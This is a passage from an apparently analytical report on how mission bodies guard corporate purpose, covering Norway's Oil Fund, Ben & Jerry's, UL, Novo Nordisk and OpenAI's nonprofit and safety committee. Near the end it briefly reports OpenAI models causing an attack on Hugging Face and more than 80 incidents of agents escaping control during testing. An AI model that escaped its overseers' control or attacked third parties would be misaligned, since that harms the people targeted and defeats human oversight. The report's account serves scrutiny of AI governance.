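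Norsk Folkehjelp, a humanitarian organisation that campaigns for stricter rules, cites a poll in which 73 percent of Norwegians said they would prefer the fund to earn slightly less if this helped to avoid human rights violations. The poll is useful evidence that the public accepts some sacrifice, but it covered only a slightly lower return. The Dutch investors in Heeb and colleagues' experiment would pay hardly any more for ten times the climate benefit, and Norwegian voters might likewise support an exclusion only if it costs the fund little.

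### The case for the politicians

Defenders of the change say that the fund's first ethical duty is to future generations. The argument has substance, since the fund helps pay for Norwegian pensions and public services. A permanent loss of 1 percent of its value would be $21 billion, or nearly $4,000 for each Norwegian. Hans Andreas Limi of the Progress Party said that the fund exists to secure the welfare of children and grandchildren and should not be a tool of foreign policy.

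It is less clear whether the duty to earn money comes first. When the Ministry of Finance announced the review in *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025), it said that a unanimous parliament had affirmed two "equally important" ethical objectives. The law does put the return objective above responsible management in general. But if earning money is also the first ethical duty, almost any profitable investment can count as ethical, and the second duty matters only when fulfilling it costs the fund little.

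Stoltenberg's appeal to the fund's purpose has a similar weakness. By law, the fund's purpose is to support pension spending, benefit present and future generations and earn the highest return at acceptable risk. The ministry chose broad index investing as the strategy for those ends. Parliament gave that strategy more weight on 4 November when it asked for a "broadly diversified, global fund", but in the same resolution it paused the exclusions.

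The defenders' other argument, that elected politicians changed the rules openly, is stronger. Parliament had backed the rules and could legitimately change them. Everyone could see which parties voted for the pause, and Stoltenberg explained his reasons in public. Directors of an AI company who quietly relax a safety policy have no comparable authority from the people they put at risk. Still, a hearing before the vote would have let the Council and outside experts question the $230 billion figure.

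### Which parts fit the definition of drift

Drift has to be lasting and undeclared, so the proposed change to the nuclear-weapons rule does not count as drift. The committee has set out the new rule and its reasons, and the government and parliament can reject the proposal. The change also looks more like a shift in moral opinion than a search for higher returns. Parliament moved in the opposite direction in 2021, when it extended the ban to platforms for nuclear weapons and added a rule against companies that sell arms to certain states at war.

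The pause is harder to judge. Parliament openly decided to stop exclusions, but it never openly decided to accept companies that contribute to war crimes. The criteria still forbid such investments, and the ministry still says that both ethical objectives matter, but the bank has lost the main power it used to enforce the criteria. The government called this arrangement temporary, so it is too early to call the change lasting, though it had been in force for more than a year by December 2026.

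The proposal to keep the Council's advice secret creates the greatest risk of drift. Suppose the Council warns the bank about ten companies over the next decade, five small and five very large, and the bank sells its shares in the small ones but keeps its shares in the large ones. Large companies would be exempt in practice, though no politician had voted to exempt them, and the bank would have published sound reasons for each sale. Only someone who could see the other five warnings would notice the pattern. Parliament could greatly reduce this risk by requiring the bank to publish the Council's warnings after a delay, perhaps two years, along with its reasons for keeping the shares.

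### A dispute about war and not about AI safety

The dispute concerned war and human rights. Artificial intelligence mattered mainly because it had helped make the technology shares so valuable. The guidelines contain no rule about reckless AI development, although the Council might try to apply the general clause on serious violations of fundamental ethical norms.

An AI safety rule might be harder for the fund to keep. The Gaza case involved identifiable victims, press reports and an election campaign, yet the exclusions lasted only about ten weeks before parliament suspended the system behind them. A warning that a company's next model might cause a disaster would have none of this support. But Norges Bank could defend pressing Microsoft or Alphabet on AI safety as a way to protect the fund's other holdings, much as American pension trustees might. The war in Gaza posed no such threat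 to those holdings. The interim rules still allow the bank to raise the subject with the companies' managers and vote its shares.

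## Case histories of companies with a mission body above the investors

Norway's parliament could suspend the Oil Fund's exclusions in a single vote because the state owns the fund. Some companies try to stop their owners from overriding the mission this way by giving power over it to a body whose members the investors did not choose. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, the product tester UL Solutions and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk have all had such a body. Only the one at Ben & Jerry's is known to have fought the owner over the mission, and so far it has lost.

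### A board that chose its own successors

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to promote progressive causes. By 1999 its share price had fallen by almost half from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company for about $326 million. To get the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual arrangement, which *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes in detail.

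The new board had 11 seats. Unilever filled two, and independent directors held the other nine. The independent directors elected their own successors, and only a majority of them could remove one.

Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. The board was primarily responsible for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in ways that a majority of directors reasonably considered inconsistent with the brand. It also decided which charities received the company's donations, but it had no control over the staff or the rest of the money.

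For about twenty years, Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board settled their disputes in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open. The board may have forced a costly choice on Unilever, but this account comes from the board's own later lawsuit, and there is no public estimate of what keeping the factory cost.

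### The 2021 decision on Israel

Since the late 1980s, the Israeli businessman Avi Zinger had held a licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel and the territories it occupies. Around 2014, activists began pressing the company's board to end sales in the territories. On 19 July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

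The announcement also promised that the ice cream would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added this against the board's wishes. The promise was hard to keep because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they live, so leaving the settlements probably meant leaving Israel.

Fried and Reiter argue that the decision fell outside the board's mandate. The merger documents listed priorities such as sustainability and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and the company's articles described the social mission as "nonpartisan". But the articles also stated that the company sought to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities". A director could in good faith have read the mission either way, and the contract left its interpretation largely to the directors.

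### What the decision cost

Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion of its roughly $150 billion market value. It had also just reported disappointing results, as rising commodity prices squeezed its profit margins. Gioino (2026), in Fortune's *Harvard Law: Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. By then Unilever had also alarmed investors with a failed bid for drugmaker GSK's consumer health business. Nobody has separated the effect of the ice cream dispute from these other causes.

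The same caution applies to the departure of Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, which Fried and Reiter count among the consequences. The headline of the news report they cite mentions the GSK bid and the arrival of an activist investor, but not ice cream.

At least six American states, acting under laws against boycotts of Israel, told their pension funds to sell Unilever shares. Gioino reports that the funds sold almost $1 billion worth. That is less than 1 percent of the company, and other investors bought the shares, so the sales alone probably did little lasting damage.

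In the legal settlement of December 2022, Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million each to human rights groups. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years buying Palestinian almonds or supporting the farmers who grow them. These commitments total at least $25 million, not including lawyers' fees and several years of management time.

The directors could object to the licence, but Unilever's shareholders bore the cost. The decision is therefore weak evidence of willingness to sacrifice, though it shows that a mission body can act against strong commercial pressure.

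In June 2022, against Ben & Jerry's wishes, Unilever settled a lawsuit brought by Zinger, the licensee, by transferring the business in Israel and the territories to him, including the rights to the Hebrew and Arabic brand names. Because he now owns the business, he no longer needs Ben & Jerry's consent to keep selling the ice cream.

### How the owner replaced the board

The board sued to stop the transfer, then settled. It sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking its statements on Gaza and, in a later version of the complaint, on President Trump. Unilever denied censorship. In 2025 Unilever also stopped giving the Ben & Jerry's Foundation about $5 million a year, saying the trustees had resisted an audit.

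In December 2025 Unilever finished separating its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum. Ben & Jerry's then announced that directors who had served more than nine years could not be re-elected, and that three directors in all were ineligible, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry's ousts board chair Mittal* (2025). One was the chair, Anuradha Mittal, who had led the board through the Israel decision. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January six of the eight board members had left, and the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever (Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud*).

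The old directors challenged their removal in court, but on 21 August 2026 federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the merger agreement did not give the independent directors or the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf over matters such as board membership. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules, and their claims over missed payments continue, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

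For anyone designing a mission guardian, the most useful lesson of the Ben & Jerry's case may be how hard a guardian's contractual protections can be to enforce. The contract said that only the independent directors could remove each other, but when the owner found another way to remove them, they had great difficulty getting a court to hear their complaint. A state attorney general can step in when a nonprofit abandons its purpose, but Ben & Jerry's board had no such outside enforcer.

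Five days after the ruling, the company announced three new independent directors: a civil rights lawyer, the head of a progressive think tank and an environmental advocate. Cohen told the Vermont news site VTDigger that they seemed like very good people but the company had added them illegally. A company spokesperson replied that the appointments complied with the merger agreement.

If the owner chose the new directors and can replace them as it did their predecessors, they are not mission guardians in the sense used here, though they may turn out to be just as stubborn as the old ones. A test would be whether they ever block something profitable and keep their seats.

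The charity is in a worse position. FoodBev Media's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation may suspend operations* reports that the foundation will stop work at the end of 2026 unless it wins in court. In July, Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). But by late August, Ben & Jerry's was planning a new charitable body to replace it. The company's spokespeople cite an unpublished audit that they say found mismanagement and conflicts of interest. Cohen strongly denies this.

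Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* reports that in September 2026 Magnum accused Mittal of abusive conduct as chair. Mittal says Magnum and Unilever vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. She is suing both companies for defamation, and no court has decided who is right.

Cohen and Magnum also disagree about whether the company's mission has drifted. Cohen says that Magnum is destroying the brand by stopping it from criticising Trump, while Magnum says that Ben & Jerry's remains a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum*). The company still campaigns on voting rights and refugee admissions. Keeping the causes that few customers mind while dropping those that anger governments would be drift, because nobody has openly decided to give up the social mission.

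### Guardians who answer to no one

Critics of mission guardians usually expect them to do too little, because guardians need investors' money and cannot run the company without its founders and staff. Fried and Reiter think guardians can also do too much.

Fried and Reiter start from the measurement problem in the multitask model. Nobody can measure "benefit to society" well enough to pay a director for it. Shareholders can at least vote out an ordinary director who performs badly, but guardians who choose their own successors face neither a financial incentive nor the threat of removal. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals". If these guardians misjudge what the mission requires, or how much power they have, nobody can correct them before the damage is done.

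The guardians of a company's mission may hurt investors while also setting back the mission itself, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". The risk grows over time because the guardians change. The first independent directors at Ben & Jerry's had served quietly on its old board, and nobody in 2000 expected their successors to fight Unilever over the West Bank.

Fried and Reiter find only three companies, Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic, in which guardians can override outside investors for the sake of a mission that sharply conflicts with profit. At Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, the investors had no legal way to dismiss the guardians, and both companies had a very public crisis. Fried and Reiter therefore recommend letting a large majority of investors remove the guardians, as Anthropic does. They admit that this also makes the guardians more likely to do too little.

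They also argue that, however good the guardians' judgement, the public may gain little when guardians reject profitable projects if only one or two companies in an industry have them. The other companies can take up those projects. This resembles the experiment in which one person taking the money was enough to kill all the mice.

Fried and Reiter acknowledge that their sample is very small. With two breakdowns in two companies, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true breakdown rate runs from about 16 to 100 percent. Even this wide range assumes a random sample, but these companies were interesting to study because of their crises. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes.

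The selection of companies is another difficulty. All three companies are supposed to have had missions that everyone understood from the start to be sharply at odds with investors' interests. But if nobody in 2000 expected a serious conflict at Ben & Jerry's, it seems to qualify partly because of what happened later. Other companies with a similar structure and an uneventful history might then belong in the sample too, which would lower the failure rate.

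It is also unclear that the board failed because it had too much power. The worst position for such a board may be to have enough power to start a fight with the owner but not enough to win it. This board could announce the end of a licence, but it could not stop Unilever from transferring the business to Zinger. If it had controlled the trademark outright, it could have let the licence expire, which might have cost Unilever just as much but would have served the mission as the directors saw it. With no power over licensing, it could not have started the fight.

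*Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025), a student article in a New York University law journal, takes a more favourable view, concluding that the independent board was "surprisingly resilient" in preserving the social mission. Control over who sat on the board worked far better than contractual promises about how Unilever would behave. Profit caps, general vetoes and mission statements gave little practical protection.

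Good evidence supported this when the article appeared in the spring of 2025. Twenty-five years after the sale to Unilever, the board had outlasted several chief executives and was still suing the company's owner. But the owner replaced the board within months of the article's publication. Van den Hoek's broader warning has held up better. She argues that the sale in 2000 "sealed its fate" because whoever owns a company eventually shapes its character.

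The removals also weaken Fried and Reiter's claim that the guardians were unaccountable. Fried and Reiter fairly reply that the legality of the removals is disputed, and that for more than four years everyone, including Unilever, acted as though the directors could not be removed. But if a determined owner can remove such a board by changing the bylaws, the board is less of a threat to investors, and a less reliable protection for the public, than the paper suggests.

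### UL: a safety tester with public shareholders

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which Fried and Reiter do not discuss, is closer to a public-safety institution than Ben & Jerry's is. It began in Chicago in 1894, when the engineer William Henry Merrill started testing electrical equipment for insurers worried about fires. For most of UL's history, a single nonprofit both wrote safety standards and charged manufacturers for testing their products against them. Products that passed could carry the UL mark.

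That combination creates two temptations. A body that writes the rules and sells the tests could make the rules stricter in order to sell more tests, or more lenient in order to please the manufacturers who pay for them. UL moved its testing into a for-profit subsidiary in 2012, and there are now three organisations:

- UL Research Institutes, a nonprofit, does safety research and controls the second nonprofit.
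- UL Standards & Engagement, also a nonprofit, writes the standards and owns most of the votes in the company.
- UL Solutions, the company, tests and certifies products for a fee.

In April 2024 the nonprofit UL Standards & Engagement sold shares in UL Solutions on the New York Stock Exchange and received all of the roughly $950 million raised. It kept more than 80 percent of the shares. Because each of those shares carries ten votes, the nonprofit also kept about 98 percent of the votes and can choose the company's whole board.

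Committees that include manufacturers, regulators, consumer representatives and testing laboratories vote on UL standards. Competitors such as Intertek can also certify products to these standards, so UL Solutions would gain only part of the extra business from a needlessly strict rule. But although one organization writes the standards and another sells the tests, the nonprofit that writes them earns dividends from the testing company.

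UL is a poor test of whether a company will give up revenue for safety, because it sells safety. In late 2015, for example, hoverboards with faulty batteries were catching fire. UL wrote a safety standard for their electrical systems and began certifying products against it in 2016, after the US consumer safety regulator had told manufacturers to comply. This probably made people safer, but it also created a new line of business for UL. In the multitask model, safety work here makes revenue work easier, so a stronger profit motive need not reduce safety work.

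UL Solutions' financial and safety goals could still conflict. Suppose a large customer's heater passes every required test, but an engineer suspects that it becomes dangerous after five years of use. Withholding the safety mark would protect the public but might send the customer to a more lenient laboratory. UL Solutions presumably faces smaller versions of this choice all the time, but test results are usually confidential.

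There seems to be no public record of the nonprofit forcing UL Solutions to give up significant revenue for safety. The two may never have seriously disagreed, or they may have settled their disagreements privately, as Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board did for twenty years. UL Solutions has had public shareholders for less than three years, so it is too early to conclude much from the lack of a record.

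### Novo Nordisk: a foundation that wanted better results

The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28 percent of Novo Nordisk's shares and 77 percent of the votes, through a holding company. According to Fried and Reiter, the objectives in its statutes are to provide a stable basis for the company's business and research, and to support medical research, hospital research on diabetes in Denmark, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes.

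Novo Nordisk had made large profits from the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, but in 2025 it was losing ground in the United States to its rival Eli Lilly. Its share price more than halved in about a year. The company replaced its chief executive and announced 9,000 job cuts.

The foundation also wanted a new board. The company's directors proposed adding some members while keeping others for continuity, but the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, wanted a much larger change. Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company, said the board had been too slow to recognise how the American market was changing. On 21 October the company's chair, Helge Lund, and the six other independent directors announced they would leave. On 14 November shareholders elected the foundation's candidates, with Sørensen as chair.

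A foundation can therefore replace almost an entire board in less than a month. This case is a counterexample to the claim that foundation owners are passive because no outside investor can put pressure on them. But the foundation used its power to improve the company's commercial results. No protective goal was at stake, and the foundation gave up no revenue.

Fried and Reiter's account would predict this, since they argue that the foundation's interests are close to those of other investors because its grants depend on the company's dividends, as the Carlsberg Foundation's do. The episode gives little evidence of what the foundation would do if a profitable drug turned out to be more dangerous than regulators believed.

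It also reduced the separation between the foundation and the company, because Sørensen now chaired both boards. Hansmann and Thomsen had found that Danish companies with more separate leadership tended to be more profitable. During a crisis, Sørensen's experience may help the company more than separation would. The same step would be riskier for a safety guardian, because the person who has to rescue sales would also lead the body meant to stop a dangerous sale.

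### Appointment, money and removal

| | Ben & Jerry's | UL Solutions | Novo Nordisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission body | Independent directors | Two linked nonprofits | Foundation |
| Who appoints its members | The directors themselves until 2025; in dispute since | The nonprofits, not the investors | Mostly the foundation's own board; employees elect some |
| Own money | None; the owner paid the directors and funded the charity | Dividends and proceeds from selling shares | Dividends and other investments |
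| Own staff | None | Yes | Yes |
| Who can remove them | On paper only fellow directors; in practice the owner | Not the investors; public authorities can act against serious abuse | Not the investors; public authorities can act against serious abuse |
| Power over the company | Limited to mission, brand and donations | Chooses the board | Chooses most of the board |

The Ben & Jerry's board was by far the weakest of the three bodies, and the only one known to have made a decision that its owner strongly opposed. Its directors depended on the owner, Unilever, even for their pay, and in 2022 they accused it of withholding that pay. The nonprofits behind UL Solutions and Novo Nordisk have money, staff and enough votes to get their way, but neither is known to have used them at the expense of profit.

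Investors are probably willing to buy shares in a company controlled by a powerful foundation because they expect the foundation to want what they want. Where a serious conflict is likely, they may insist on limiting the mission body's powers, as Unilever did. If so, strong mission bodies will mostly exist where they are least needed, and their good record will be weak evidence of how they would perform at companies where safety is expensive.

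A foundation with its own money can hire experts or lawyers without the managers' permission, but if the money comes from dividends, the foundation also depends on the company's profits. The Ben & Jerry's directors had no stake in the profits, but they also had no means of support once the owner turned against them. UL's share sale offers a partial solution. If the nonprofit invests the $950 million outside UL Solutions, it can pay its own staff for many years, even if it has to make a decision that hurts the company.

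## OpenAI: nonprofit control in documents and decisions

Unlike the Ben & Jerry's directors, the OpenAI Foundation has a large fortune of its own and the votes to choose the company's board. Unlike the foundation behind Novo Nordisk, it also has a mission that could seriously reduce profits. On paper it used to have even more power, but it gave up much of its control in 2025 as the company needed ever larger amounts of investors' money.

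### From charity to capped-profit company

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and several AI researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Under its certificate of incorporation, it was "not organized for the private gain of any person". The board controlled the research, hiring and budget, and OpenAI had no investors who could object. But OpenAI had difficulty raising money. The founders announced $1 billion in pledges, and OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations.

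In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Investors' profits were capped at no more than a hundred times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The company advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and said its mission came before any obligation to make a profit.

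The nonprofit gave up little legal control in 2019. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit kept management-level control of the business and reserved the right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided never to sell it. But the company now depended on employees who held stakes in future profits and on Microsoft, which supplied the computers and wanted a return.

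### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six board members dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples. Microsoft, which had by then committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. A planned sale of employee shares, at a valuation of about $86 billion, was in doubt. Late on 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats.

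Accounts differ on whether the board removed Sam Altman over safety. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because directors cannot oversee safety if they cannot trust what the chief executive tells them about it.

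The crisis could have destroyed OpenAI. Toner reportedly told executives at the time that even the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. The board had the legal power to let that happen, but changed its mind within five days.

The episode is better evidence of the board's practical power than of its willingness to give up profit for safety, because nobody had asked it to choose between a safe product and a profitable one. The directors could quickly dismiss one person, but they could not replace the "superstakeholders" described in the theory section, here 700 employees and Microsoft with its data centres. The directors also weakened their position by not explaining the dismissal. A board that had published its reasons and had a successor ready might have held out longer, so the outcome does not prove that employees and suppliers will always win.

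### The missing word "safely"

American charities describe their mission in their annual tax returns. OpenAI's returns used to say that it wanted to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The 2024 return says only that the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website published a year after the restructuring, treats the change as removing safety from the mission.

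The change to the mission wording in OpenAI's tax return shows very little. OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles from 2018, already used the shorter wording and has a separate section on long-term safety. The tax return also does not bind the company. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General ties the company to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Delaware's attorney general describes that mission as including safe development of the technology.

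The other deletion, of the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", may be more revealing. By the end of 2025 the nonprofit owned ordinary shares worth well over $100 billion, and it would have been odd to keep the phrase, though it had been hard to take literally since 2019.

*OpenAI Report Card* also lists four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over about two years. The dissolutions are stronger evidence than a sentence in a tax return, though members of those teams may have continued the same work elsewhere in the company.

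### What the nonprofit gave up in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control altogether. The company would have run itself, and the nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder with programmes in health care, education and science. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, had begun a review two months earlier. After she and her Californian colleague Rob Bonta intervened, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. Not For Private Gain compared the old structure, the proposal and the outcome:

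| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | In all decisions | No | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the business | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints the company's directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to those two powers |
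| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26 percent, plus a right to more shares if the price rises tenfold |

The result looks better than the proposal but worse than the old structure. The old structure is probably the fairer comparison, because OpenAI had promised it to donors, employees and the public. However, the board's control before 2025 was weaker than it appears in the table, since it had failed the one time the board used it against the chief executive. A narrower power that a state can enforce may protect the public better than a broad one that directors are afraid to use.

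The biggest loss is that, outside safety and security, OpenAI's directors may balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests, as the directors of any other public benefit corporation may. This would include decisions about lobbying against a safety law.

### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI made about twenty commitments each to Delaware and California. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists eight of the main ones, and California's are in the signed memorandum.

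The most important provision requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest". If three more weeks of testing would cost $500 million in sales, they must ignore that loss. They may still consider what patients or students lose by waiting for a better model, because benefiting those people is part of the mission. A director who wants to release a product can therefore usually find a permissible argument for it.

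Neither document defines a safety and security issue, beyond including whatever the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) decides. If managers cut a testing period from six weeks to three, they might call it a scheduling decision, and the rule would then protect the public only if someone insisted that the cut was a safety issue.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can demand precautions and halt releases. The agreement with California also promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. That right is in a separate contract, which OpenAI has not published. OpenAI also has not published the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

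The Foundation holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, as can a two-thirds vote of shareholders, though shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation held 26 percent of the shares when the restructuring closed, so a vote to remove a director against its wishes would have needed about 90 percent of the remaining shares. Investors could therefore, with great difficulty, remove a director they thought too cautious, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

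The last main commitment was meant to separate the two boards a little. The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board and observes the company's meetings without a vote. A second director had to do the same within a year. All the others could sit on both boards, so they appoint and supervise themselves. OpenAI defends this overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance", and it does prevent a repeat of 2023, when a small outside board knew too little and surprised everyone. But it also makes disagreement between the two boards very unlikely.

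### The Foundation's stake

After OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) estimated that the Foundation's share had fallen to about 22 percent, worth about $190 billion. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit stood to gain mainly if investors' profits exceeded their caps, but now it gains whenever the share price rises. In terms of the multitask model, the restructuring gave the nonprofit, which is meant to guard the mission, a much larger reward for revenue.

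The rule against considering stockholders' interests should stop directors from letting that reward influence their safety decisions. But the Foundation regards its spending on curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks as part of the mission. Directors could tell themselves that they are thinking only of the mission when they seek a higher share price, because it pays for more of this work.

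The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive additional shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 16.6 percent a year. Not For Private Gain raised the concern in 2025 that the warrant would make the nonprofit favour speed. The long horizon weakens this concern, since a delay of a few weeks will hardly affect the share price in 2040.

A more serious problem may be that the warrant rewards risk-taking. Suppose the directors can choose between a cautious plan that is certain to multiply the share price by nine and a risky plan with even chances of multiplying it by three or by thirteen. The risky plan's average result is lower, at eight times the starting price, but only that plan could make the warrant pay out. The Foundation's ordinary shares would be worth more on average under the cautious plan. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant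 could yield, so outsiders cannot tell which incentive is stronger.

### OpenAI's case for raising capital

OpenAI's defence starts from its 2018 charter, which argued that the organisation had to be at the forefront of AI to influence the effects of AGI, and that advocacy alone would not be enough. Staying at the forefront costs far more than donors will give. Before the restructuring, OpenAI said the change would let the company "raise the capital required to accomplish our mission", and that the nonprofit's resources would grow with the business.

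OpenAI has long maintained that it should release models in stages, so that people can adapt to them and its engineers can find failures while the models are still fairly weak. Releasing products also brings in paying customers, who finance the research. A group of nonprofits and labour leaders wanted California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In a letter to the state's attorney general, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the group of "serious misconceptions".

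OpenAI could not have trained any of its recent models with $130 million in donations, and a charity that publishes papers about other companies' AI has little influence over what they build. But the argument for raising more capital also depends on OpenAI being more careful than whichever company would otherwise lead. Its competitors can claim the same about themselves, and if they all act on that claim, they will end up racing each other.

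In its charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. California and Delaware made the company adopt the charter in 2025. However, Not For Private Gain notes that the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it is not legally binding in the way the rule on safety decisions is. Not For Private Gain also found little public indication of how OpenAI regards the promise today.

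Gradual release helps with harms that appear slowly and that the company can correct, such as bad medical advice, but not when a model causes damage before its release, as happened in July 2026.

OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* goes further, saying the new structure "ensures the company's mission and commercial success advance together". No structure can ensure that, and the committee would not need the power to halt a release if the two always advanced together.

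### The committee's record

When the restructuring closed, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's May 2026 testimony that the SSC twice requested a delay is some evidence that the nonprofit has done so.

Kolter spoke of requests, though the committee can give orders. It may not have needed to give any, because managers who know that a committee can halt a release will often agree to wait. OpenAI's managers may also have agreed because the committee asked for little.

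At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit's role more narrowly. He said the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the committee's powers. Still, he leads the nonprofit board, which is supposed to supervise the company's safety.

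The attack on Hugging Face came two months later. OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The company has since acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and has publicly disclosed 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC had heard about the earlier escapes. The company said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. The committee's power to halt releases could not have helped, because the models were still in testing. But the agreements also have it oversee how OpenAI develops models, so it could probably have insisted on better isolation or monitoring if it had known. If managers did not tell the committee about the escapes, it needs better access to information, but if they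 did, the more serious question is what it did in response.

In August OpenAI paused some training and testing of its Astra models because it decided the models might have critical hacking abilities and the work did not yet meet its strictest security standard. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The pause cost money by leaving computers idle and delaying a product, so it has a better claim to being a costly choice than most of OpenAI's announcements. But it came a few weeks after a public embarrassment, when carrying on as before would also have hurt the company. Not For Private Gain reports the pause but does not mention the SSC playing any part in it.

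### The critics' scorecard

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain went through 20 of OpenAI's commitments one by one. The coalition opposed the restructuring, so its favourable findings carry more weight than its unfavourable ones:

| Verdict | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant, with no public evidence of a breach | 8 |
| Partly compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
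| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 |

The critics found no definite breach, but they could confirm only a quarter of the commitments. For many of the others, they had to presume compliance because OpenAI had published nothing to show whether it had kept them.

Two of the three potential breaches concern the committee's work. The coalition doubts that the company considered only the mission when it decided how to test its models. It also doubts that the Foundation has enough staff and other resources for oversight. The second problem is fairly easy to solve under the agreement with California. If the company and the Foundation disagree about how much help the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides, so if the committee lacks staff, the Foundation has either not asked for more or not insisted.

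The third concerns independence. Altman is the only director who works for the company, but by the coalition's count, six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of them run banks that are large OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the agreements, and that Altman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally owned shares in Cerebras. The agreement lets the company's own board judge whether such interests compromise a director's independence.

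OpenAI also promised to report publicly at least once a year on progress toward its mission. The first anniversary of the restructuring passed in late October 2026, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a report. The coalition had asked OpenAI to explain in the report how the SSC has used its powers and what it knew about the incidents. Answering those questions would do more to settle the argument about nonprofit control than any further commitment.

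### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advises the US government on testing AI models. He will not take part in the government's model evaluations or its other work on OpenAI. He is only an observer on the company's board, so he became the second director to serve only the nonprofit, about seven weeks before the deadline.

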